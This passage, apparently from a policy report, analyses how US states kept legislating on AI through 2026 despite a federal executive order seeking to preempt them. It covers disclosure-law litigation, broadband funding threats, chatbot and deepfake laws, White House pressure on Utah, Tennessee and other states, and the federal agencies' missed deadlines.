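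The claim that federal regulations already preempt state AI laws is weaker still. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn thought it unlikely that any federal scheme would displace the main Colorado or California laws. Bullock adds that companies could have brought such a claim themselves, but as of December 2025 he knew of none that had done so against the most notable state laws. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), a review from three months later, the law firm Ropes & Gray also expected the administration's legal theories to face significant obstacles.

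### Disclosure laws and free speech

The task force may also sue on any other ground the Attorney General thinks valid. The most promising is probably the First Amendment, which limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A company can therefore object when a state makes it publish information about its products.

The outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

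- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** is for commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is for required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws pass.

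States want courts to judge AI disclosure laws under the *Zauderer* test, which courts have used to uphold country-of-origin labels on meat. Companies have had some success arguing for a stricter test. In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required disclosures from crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since blocked two California laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required online services to assess risks to children. But in 2019 the same court upheld a local rule that required shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones.

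The first major test for AI concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their systems. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026 (decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient one, and he warned that xAI might still win once the case developed further.

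The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

Another Ninth Circuit decision, on climate disclosure, suggests which disclosures the court may let states require. On 9 November 2026 it let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it blocked the state from requiring reports on climate-related financial risks and on other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The judges thought those requirements probably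 violated the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

This roughly matches the advice Sokhansanj and Arnold had given legislators in June, which was to ask companies for facts about their products and avoid making them give opinions on contested questions. The distinction could be a problem for AI laws, because a developer can report a test score as a fact, but whether its model might cause a catastrophe is a judgement.

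### Conditions on federal money

Threats to funding can influence a state even if its laws would survive in court. Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway funds if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. According to *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025), a law review article that predates the order, such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not coerce the state.

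The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), comparing Congress's threat to the states to "a gun to the head". Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid funds.

Congress had set the condition in both cases, but it has set no such condition for BEAD, the broadband programme, and this is the main weakness of section 5(a). Congress chose a formula for dividing the money among the states, and Bullock sees nothing in the statute that lets the Commerce Department withhold that money over unrelated policies. The order's stated justification is that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously because a transparency rule for AI companies would hardly affect anyone laying cable.

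A recent case supports the states. The Department of Transportation had tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on grant conditions.

But the administration has better defences for BEAD. The statute exempts the programme's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states would normally use to challenge an arbitrary decision. It also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this protection does not cover an agency that exceeds its powers, though courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. The order also limits the condition to what federal law allows, which makes it harder to challenge before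 the department applies it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the threat matters. The non-deployment funds, left over once states have paid for networks, total about $21 billion across all states and territories. Gibson Dunn doubted that this was enough to change many states' behaviour, especially California's. Bullock thought section 5 had more potential than any other part of the order to affect state legislation, because even a state that would eventually win in court could wait years for its money. He cites two conservative analysts who argue that small Republican states with large rural populations need the funds most, while California and New York can afford to lose them. If they are right, the order would put the most pressure on the president's allies.

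Section 5(b) could involve far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. A state with an offending law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. Congress has given agencies more freedom over some grants than others, so each programme would raise its own legal questions. Most of the programmes were never meant to influence AI policy, and Gibson Dunn expected agencies to find little money they could lawfully withhold.

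### The FCC and the FTC

An FCC disclosure standard could in principle displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act if the agency had authority over AI developers. But the FCC mainly regulates telecommunications services, such as mobile phone networks. It has only incidental authority over information services, which create, store or process information, and AI usually falls into that category. Gibson Dunn also examined the two provisions the FCC has relied on for preemption. Neither has much to do with AI safety reports, since one concerns state laws that keep companies from offering telecommunications services and the other concerns entry and prices in the mobile phone market.

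The administration would need a court to accept a much broader reading of the Communications Act. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act gave it such power. But the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and it expects agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of major importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The order itself is easier to defend, because it only requires the FCC to open a proceeding to decide whether to adopt a standard.

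The FTC's task involves a newer theory, based on the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices. A developer might adjust how its hiring tool ranks job applicants to comply with a state ban on discrimination. Under the order's theory, the original ranking was the tool's truthful output, so the adjusted one is deceptive, and federal law overrides the state law that required it.

Colorado's 2024 act did not require false outputs, and it prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful. A company could also avoid deceiving customers by telling them how it had adjusted the ranking, and the unadjusted ranking may not be truthful if the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. The argument would be good against a state law that did require companies to deceive their customers, because no company could obey both that law and the federal statute. Under President Biden, the FTC had used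 the same statute to warn companies against selling racially biased algorithms. Bullock knew of no case in which the agency had used it to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer protection laws, and Sehgal told Vermont legislators that such preemption was probably not possible.

A policy statement is not a regulation and cannot preempt state law by itself. But the FTC uses these statements to guide its enforcement, so a developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state might worry about a federal investigation.

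### How the order would affect one state law

A hypothetical law illustrates how these tools would work. Suppose a western state passes a law on 1 February 2026 that takes effect on 1 July. The law requires every large AI developer that offers a model in the state, wherever its offices are, to publish the results of its safety tests and its own assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

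The task force could sue at once and ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. Its commerce argument would probably fail because the law treats local and outside developers alike, and a developer could publish one report for the whole country. The free speech argument would be stronger, particularly against the catastrophe assessment, which resembles the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. The test results would be more likely to survive because they are closer to plain facts.

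A first ruling might come within a few months. Bernal ruled on AB 2013 about two months after it took effect. Appeals take much longer. Business groups challenged California's climate laws in 2024. The Ninth Circuit suspended one of them in November 2025 but took another year to issue its decision.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department could put the law on its March list. The law would stay in force, but the state would lose eligibility for BEAD non-deployment funds under the department's notice. This would probably be the fastest way to put pressure on the state, since a lawsuit to recover the money could last for years. However, the order requires only one evaluation of "existing" laws, so the BEAD condition would not clearly apply to a law passed in April. Other agencies could still consider such a law when awarding their own grants.

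If the list appeared on 11 March, the FCC would have until 9 June to open its proceeding. It would then have to collect public comments, write a rule and defend it in court, so a binding federal standard before 2027 would be unlikely. The FTC's policy statement would barely affect the law, because publishing test results does not change a model's output to users.

Congress could override the law completely, and the exceptions in section 8 would not protect it because it does not concern child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. But the president's advisers have no deadline for their draft, and Congress has no duty to consider it. Developers would therefore have to obey the law from 1 July unless a judge had suspended it. In December 2025, Gibson Dunn similarly advised companies to keep complying with real state laws.

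### The first responses

Officials in more than half a dozen states, including Florida, Texas, California and New York, said they would keep enforcing their AI laws or pass new ones, according to PYMNTS's *States Vow to Plow Ahead With AI Regulations Despite Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). A spokesperson for Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, called the order "unlawful". Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin, also a Democrat, wrote to Trump that it was "breathtaking" to threaten Wisconsin's funding over bipartisan laws against AI-generated sexual material and deceptive political ads.

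The most prominent Republican critic was Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had recently proposed an AI "bill of rights" for his state. He wrote on social media that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", and he said Florida would go ahead. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that some other Republican governors and Trump supporters thought the White House was putting AI companies' interests ahead of states' rights. Gibson Dunn attributes the exceptions in section 8 to pressure from Republican states such as Florida.

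California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state assembly who has written several AI bills, called the order "a dangerous attack on states' constitutional authority". Becker predicted "massive confusion in the industry". The industry's supporters were more pleased. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said the order gave developers room to innovate "while Congress finishes the job".

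California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more cautious than the legislators, although his office had already sued the Trump administration 49 times that year. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said the day after the signing. Lawmakers in both parties were interested in fighting the order, but Gibson Dunn warned that an early lawsuit might fail because most of the order only tells agencies to act later. A court would probably have told the states to wait until an agency acted.

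## January to June 2026: state legislatures carry on, and a few hold back

Around the start of April 2026, less than four months after Trump signed his order, the New York Times published Cecilia Kang's report "States Plow Ahead With A.I. Regulation, Defying Trump". Kang reported that states were considering more than 1,500 AI bills. Forty states already had more than 100 AI laws between them, on subjects including young people's use of chatbots, copyrighted training data and security testing. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on Kang's report, gives examples from California, Colorado, Minnesota, New York, Ohio and Utah.

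The spring sessions mostly support Kang. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, only 12 fewer than by the same date in 2025. But the laws came from 29 states, down from 39, and most broad proposals failed. Several Republican legislatures dropped or scaled back AI bills after the White House objected.

### How many bills, and how many laws

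Kang's figure is close to that of MultiState, the firm that tracks state legislation. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills from 45 states by March. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of state lawmakers, was tracking only about half as many, just over 800, by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

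Much of the gap probably comes from what each tracker counts as an AI bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* says the firm counts bills on study committees, school programmes, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition, and even bills that would shield AI companies from regulation. Its total therefore reflects how much AI interests legislators, but not how much they want to regulate it.

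Most bills also fail. In 2025, 144 of the 1,208 bills that MultiState tracked became law, or about 12%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 67 laws on deepfakes, 22 that apply only to public bodies, 27 that require nothing of anyone, and only 28 that place specific duties on private developers or deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, counts only measures that affect private companies. Its report *The State of State AI* lists 20 for 2025, and its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 for 2023 through 2025.

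| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 bills, 144 laws | 1,561 bills by March |
| NCSL | AI-focused bills | Over 1,000 bills, about 100 measures adopted | Over 800 bills by 20 March |
| New York University (Brennen) | AI laws, with data centre laws counted separately | 159 laws, 121 of them by 1 July | 109 laws by 1 July |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Measures affecting private companies | 210 bills, 20 passed | Nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone |

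The NCSL figures for 2025 come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the chatbot figure from Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Kang's figure of more than 100 laws is about what NCSL found for 2025 alone. The law firm Orrick counts laws from every year, and its *AI Law Center* (2026) listed more than 200 by April.

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which makes it harder to compare 2026 with 2025. This could explain up to four of the ten states missing from Brennen's count. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July, these four had no regular session in 2026 and ten were still in session. The other seven legislatures had met and adjourned without passing a law on AI.

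Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws, but he could not find a simple pattern. By July, 14 of the 23 states under full Republican control (61%) had passed an AI law, compared with 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69%). The legislatures of three Republican states did not meet, and excluding those states raises the Republican share to 70%.

The states with the most broadband money did not clearly hold back either. States that had passed AI laws by July had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, against $921 million for the rest, but that gap depends on California, which has a very large allocation and usually passes its laws in late summer. Counting California among the states with new laws reverses the result, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for those without. Governor Newsom had signed a large batch of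 AI bills by 30 September, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*.

### Chatbots, children and false therapists

Companion chatbots attracted more legislation than any other AI topic. Brennen counted over 100 bills and 14 new laws, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled states. In 2025 only California and New York passed such laws. MultiState counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws in late June, so even this count depends on the definition.

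Most of the new laws build on those of California and New York. They require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human, to respond when a user mentions suicide, and to keep sexual content away from minors. Three of them show how far the details vary:

- Washington's HB 2225 requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human, and their operators must detect and respond to messages about self-harm.
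- Connecticut's SB 5 bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and has given parents tools to manage their child's use.
- Nebraska's LB 1185 covers publicly available conversational AI in general. It passed 49 to 0 and takes effect in July 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

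The parties disagree mainly about children. Republican bills more often require companies to verify users' ages and give parents control. Age checks can protect children better than a warning, but they usually require adults to prove their age too.

States also differ on who can enforce the rules. Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue, which gives families a remedy when the state does not act. Engine, a lobby group for start-ups, objects that private lawsuits also invite bad-faith claims against small companies. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) adds that chatbot rules can reach tutoring, translation and customer service tools as well as companion chatbots. In December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about inconsistent definitions (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial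 Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Age checks and the risk of private lawsuits are harder to standardise than disclosure.

Some legislators wanted to regulate more than on-screen chatbots. In June, New York's legislature passed a five-year ban on AI-enabled children's toys. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

Several states dealt separately with AI that poses as a therapist. Tennessee and Idaho passed laws on this in the week before 3 April. Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits AI from representing itself as a mental health professional. Maine went further with LD 2082, which Engine describes as a ban on therapy chatbots. Colorado's HB 1195 restricts the use of AI in therapy.

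A rule against impersonation still allows a company to offer an app that helps people with anxiety, provided the company is honest about what the app is, while a ban removes good and bad products alike. Utah's 2025 law took a middle course by requiring disclosure and rewarding companies that documented their safeguards. Existing law may also cover the worst cases. Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that Pennsylvania's medical board accused a chatbot called "Emilie" of practising medicine unlawfully.

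### Insurers, deepfakes and prices

Health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, known as prior authorisation. Insurers can use software to review these requests, and the worry is that it will reject them based on statistical patterns without anyone examining the patient's records. At least six states passed laws on this use of software in the first half of 2026, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington.

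Colorado's HB 1139 bars health insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups of people. A qualified person must make the final decision whenever AI recommends a denial. Utah also stopped health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input. Human review could become a formality if the reviewer simply accepts each recommendation, but Epstein Becker Green reports that some of the new laws also require enough documentation for a patient to appeal. These laws are fairly safe from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause because a 1945 federal statute leaves insurance regulation mostly to the states.

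The new deepfake laws put more responsibility on companies. Minnesota passed the first law against "nudification" tools, which alter a photograph so that the person in it appears naked. HF 1606 prohibits online services from offering them, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation, and lets victims sue. Earlier laws mostly punished the person who made or shared the image, whom victims often cannot find. Utah's Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act bars platforms from distributing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. Another Utah law, SB 256, expands the state's protections against defamation and identity abuse to cover AI-generated content.

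Washington's SB 5886 gave people a property right in forged likenesses of themselves. An Ohio law that took effect in late March bans using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission in order to sell a product or produce intimate images.

Political deepfakes are legally riskier for states to regulate. By July, 31 states had laws on them. Some require a label and others prohibit deceptive deepfakes, usually in the 90 days before an election. In private lawsuits, federal courts have blocked statutes in California and Hawaii that probably violated the First Amendment, so a state AI law can fail even if the White House never mentions it.

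Maryland became the first state to ban "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses data about a customer to set the price that customer sees. Its Protection from Predatory Pricing Act (HB 895) took effect on 1 October. Brennen also lists Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska among the states that limited AI-driven pricing. In June, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban the use of personal data in pricing, and sent it to Hochul. Such laws typically still allow loyalty programmes and discounts, so legislators are mainly trying to stop companies from charging someone more because of what they know about that person.

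### Narrower laws, and Republican interest in them

Most of these laws cover one product or one use of AI. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination fared much worse, and Brennen calls the result a "near total collapse". In May, Colorado replaced its own 2024 act with a law that mainly requires notices to consumers. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, had failed two years in a row to pass a comprehensive AI bill. His third attempt, SB 5, passed after he dropped many of the duties on developers and deployers. The law requires employers to disclose their use of AI to job applicants, and creates a sandbox for testing new products.

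Virginia's governor vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025. In 2026 the state passed HB 797, which only orders a study of whether independent organisations could assess AI systems. New York's Senate still supported the broad approach and passed a bill that would require independent audits of high-risk systems, but the bill also needed the Assembly's approval.

The order cannot have caused all of this, because the retreat began before Trump signed it. Colorado had already delayed its act, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that legislators in 2025 were choosing disclosure requirements over duties such as impact assessments. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) describes how governors had vetoed or obstructed several broad bills they considered too burdensome for the industry. But the order's criticism of Colorado's act gave cautious legislators another reason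 not to copy it.

The order may also have steered legislators towards particular subjects. Many people treated its exceptions for child safety and data centres as a sign of which state laws were safe, although the exceptions applied only to the draft federal bill. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes companion chatbots as a "safer path" for that reason. States also passed 28 data centre laws by July. Many increased state control of the industry, whereas most earlier laws had offered tax breaks. Oklahoma, for instance, required electricity companies to create tariffs that make data centres pay the costs they impose on the network. Brennen thinks teenagers' suicides and rising electricity bills would have drawn attention to both subjects anyway.

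Republicans and Democrats in different states increasingly passed AI laws on the same subjects, but only 31% of the AI laws passed by July had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as the 32% in 2025. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease federal pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles".

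### California's order and the right to compute

On 30 March, Governor Newsom responded to the federal campaign with an executive order requiring that any AI tool used by California's government protect privacy, support civil rights and mitigate bias. Like Trump's order, it binds only the executive branch. But California is a large customer, so a company that wants the state's business may change a product it also sells elsewhere.

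The order is also difficult for the federal government to challenge. Trump had said the federal bill should leave states' own purchase and use of AI alone, and courts generally give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The policies still conflict, because Newsom wants suppliers to reduce bias and Trump objects to some state measures against bias as "ideological".

A few states have moved in the opposite direction with "right to compute" laws, which limit their own governments' power to restrict computing. Montana passed the first, SB 212, in 2025. A public body there that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. A ban on using AI to commit fraud would probably pass, but a general licensing requirement for AI models might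 not.

Montana's law is partly deregulatory, but it also requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company can meet that duty by following federal requirements. Accepting federal compliance is one way for a state to avoid adding to the patchwork of state rules without waiting for Congress to preempt them.

Supporters see such laws as protection for people who build or use AI, but the practical effect is limited. Montana cannot protect a company from Colorado's rules, and its legislature can pass a later statute that makes an exception. Other states tried to encourage AI without creating a new right. Arizona's House set up a committee on AI and innovation, and the state's legislators advanced a measure directing state agencies to look for uses of AI and remove rules that hinder them.

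### The Utah bill

The White House had more success opposing individual bills than discouraging state legislation altogether. Its best-known target was HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House. The bill resembled the frontier AI laws in California and New York. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $3 million. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

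Fiefia had been moved by the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. A House committee approved the bill unanimously on 27 January.

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" and gave no reason beyond the administration's AI agenda. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the preceding weeks and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, near the end of the session, and the House never voted on it.

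The bill stalled before the memo, which complicates the claim that the memo killed it. Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks Utah bills, dates the bill's arrival on the House floor to about 5 February, and KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that it had been stuck since the beginning of the month. The private calls may still have come before the delay.

Utah's Republican leaders also gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and needed more study. He had earlier said he understood the administration's concerns about national security (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, objected that Fiefia was regulating the technology rather than a particular use of it. Utah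 had regulated particular uses since 2024.

Legislative leaders acted on this distinction when they backed Fiefia's other bill, on companion chatbots, which passed the House and advanced in the Senate during the same weeks. Governor Spencer Cox made a similar distinction. He said regulation should be left to the states, but he treated developing a model in competition with China differently from selling "sexualized chatbots" to children in Utah.

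The bill's supporters thought the memo was decisive. Melissa McKay, a child safety advocate, told Axios that it had caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). In a January poll, more than 90% of Utah voters supported each part of the bill. In another poll, 80% thought parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, but 87% still wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses.

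Leaders already doubted the bill, and the memo probably made them unwilling to defend it. Without the memo, they might have negotiated a narrower version, as Utah's legislature has often done with AI laws. The White House made that compromise much harder by calling the bill unfixable.

### Florida, Tennessee and other Republican states

Florida's case is weaker evidence of federal influence. Governor DeSantis's AI "bill of rights" covered data privacy, the use of people's likenesses and parents' control over children's access to companion chatbots. It would also have required companies to tell customers when they were talking to a machine. The state Senate passed it in early March, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, refused to bring it to a vote. He said he shared the White House's view that AI regulation was a federal matter. DeSantis replied that the federal government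 was not acting.

National Review's *Trump Is Correct* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials had contacted legislators and governors' offices in Florida and Utah. But Perez may have needed little persuading, because he and DeSantis had been fighting publicly since early 2025 over immigration and the state budget, and refusing one of the governor's priorities also suited him politically. The order gave him a respectable reason to refuse, although the bill's many protections for children put it partly within the area that Trump had promised to leave to the states.

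Tennessee provides the best evidence that the White House changed a bill. Republican state senator Ken Yager had proposed safety and transparency rules for frontier developers and protections for young chatbot users. On 7 April he told a committee that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The amendment removed the rules for frontier developers and left only the chatbot protections. In Nebraska, a Republican bill on frontier models was changed in the same way after White House officials spoke to legislators there.

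An administration official told Axios that the White House was "eager to work with partners" on a national framework. A person familiar with the talks described them as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities. By that account, the officials were doing ordinary, lawful lobbying. Their position was unusual, though, because the administration was also threatening the states' federal grants.

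The threat to broadband funding seems to have mattered most in Missouri. A bill by Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, on liability for harm caused by AI stalled over fears that the state would lose about $900 million of that funding. PYMNTS quotes Nicola as saying he was "offended that the president would threaten us". Lawmakers in Virginia, where Democrats controlled the legislature, also held back on AI legislation partly because of the threat, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Louisiana, legislators shelved several AI bills in March, while the White House was contacting lawmakers in the state (Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations*).

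Missouri's experience fits Bullock's prediction about the funding threat and the warning that the threat would affect Trump's allies most. Newsom could gain politically by defying the president, while a Republican legislator who did so risked losing the state's funding and angering the president.

### What else could explain the failures

Most AI bills fail even without White House pressure, so a few failures are little evidence of its influence. Frontier bills also did poorly in Democratic states, where the administration had much less influence. Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier law in the first half of the year. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model.

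Industry lobbying is another possible cause. MultiState concluded in September that both federal pressure and industry opposition had stalled state regulation early in the year. Their effects are hard to separate because federal officials and industry often favoured the same result. Some Republicans also sincerely believed that Congress should set the rules for the most powerful models, a view that many critics of the order share.

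Those explanations could account for Florida, and perhaps for much of what happened in Utah. They do not account for Tennessee, where the sponsor named the White House as the source of the amendment on the day he accepted it. In Tennessee and Nebraska, legislators also removed the frontier rules that the administration opposed and kept the chatbot rules that it tolerated, a pattern that ordinary failure would not produce.

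The federal campaign therefore probably changed several bills without much reducing the number of laws. Its full effect is harder to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. By contrast, Thad Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's House who had signed the March letter to Trump, was rewriting his bill to deny AI systems legal personhood. He told Axios that he would ask for the White House's views, but only once the bill was ready.

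## March to December 2026: federal agencies miss the order's deadlines

White House officials pressed state legislators to drop their bills, but most federal agencies fell behind on the work that would have given that pressure some legal force. Only the Justice Department was on time, setting up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. The Commerce Department had two tasks due on 11 March and appears to have finished neither by early December. The FTC released a draft of its policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late.

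| Agency and task | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice: AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce: list of onerous state laws | 11 March | No sign of publication |
| Commerce: notice denying BEAD non-deployment funds | 11 March | No sign of publication |
| FCC: proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not yet due |
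| FTC: policy statement on "truthful outputs" | 11 March | Draft released on 1 July, no sign of a final version |

The order set no deadline for two other tasks. One was to write recommendations for a federal law, which the White House released on 20 March. The other was for every agency to consider putting conditions on its discretionary grants, but without Commerce's list, agencies have little guidance on which state laws count as onerous.

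### The list of onerous laws

Much of the order depends on Commerce's list. It would show states which laws could cost them broadband money, identify some laws for referral to the task force and start the FCC's 90-day deadline.

The FTC and the Commerce Department both missed the March deadline. The FTC had not released even a draft of its policy statement by 11 March, and Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation on 22 June that Commerce had yet to publish either its evaluation of state laws or its broadband notice. On 30 June, the official in charge of the broadband money told Congress that the review was still unfinished. Some accounts wrongly treat the deadline as met. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), for example, reports that the FTC issued its statement on 11 March in coordination with Commerce's assessment of state laws.

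The department had probably still not published the list by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, describes the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. That account does not include an official list of onerous laws, which would have belonged there.

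Some Republicans in Congress had wanted their own states' laws on the list. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 19 February, congressmen Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York named Colorado's 2024 act, New York's RAISE Act and a New York City ordinance that requires employers to check AI hiring tools for unequal effects on protected groups. Under the order, listing the two state laws would have made both states ineligible for the leftover broadband money. Against Colorado's act, the congressmen cited the Common Sense Institute's estimate of 40,000 lost jobs, which rests on an assumed rise in costs. One of their objections to the RAISE Act was that it could apply to a model developed or operated only partly in New York.

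Colorado replaced its act in May, so a list published on time would soon have been out of date. Jung thought the administration had changed its strategy to focus on Congress.

The delay also helps the administration legally, whether or not officials intended it. States cannot easily challenge a list that does not exist, and California's attorney general had said he would sue only once there was an action to challenge. Legislators still have to guess whether a bill would cost their state money, and that uncertainty stalled a bill in Missouri.

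### Twenty billion dollars on hold

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law to bring internet service to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme. Each state proposes which companies will build networks and where, and NTIA approves the plan. In 2025 the agency told states to concentrate on the cheapest ways of connecting people, which probably increased the amount left over. This leftover money, called non-deployment funds, is now about half of the programme's $42 billion.

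States need guidance from NTIA before they can use this money. The agency delayed that guidance in March, the same month its notice on AI laws was due. The delay affected every state, including those with no AI laws.

Members of both parties pressed NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, about the broadband funds at a House hearing on 30 June. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), Roth promised guidance "this summer" but gave no date. Richard Hudson, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted some of the money spent on modernising emergency call systems. Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether states with AI laws would lose their share. Roth answered that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that the agency had made "no final decision" on the notice.

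Matsui, who co-sponsored a bill to repeal Trump's order, replied that Congress had not made broadband funding depend on whether a state regulates AI. This is also the main legal objection to the condition.

At the time of the hearing, California and Illinois were the only states still waiting for NTIA to approve their main broadband plans. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, doubted this was a coincidence, since both states are strongly Democratic. Roth denied holding California to a different standard. NTIA had approved both plans by early September.

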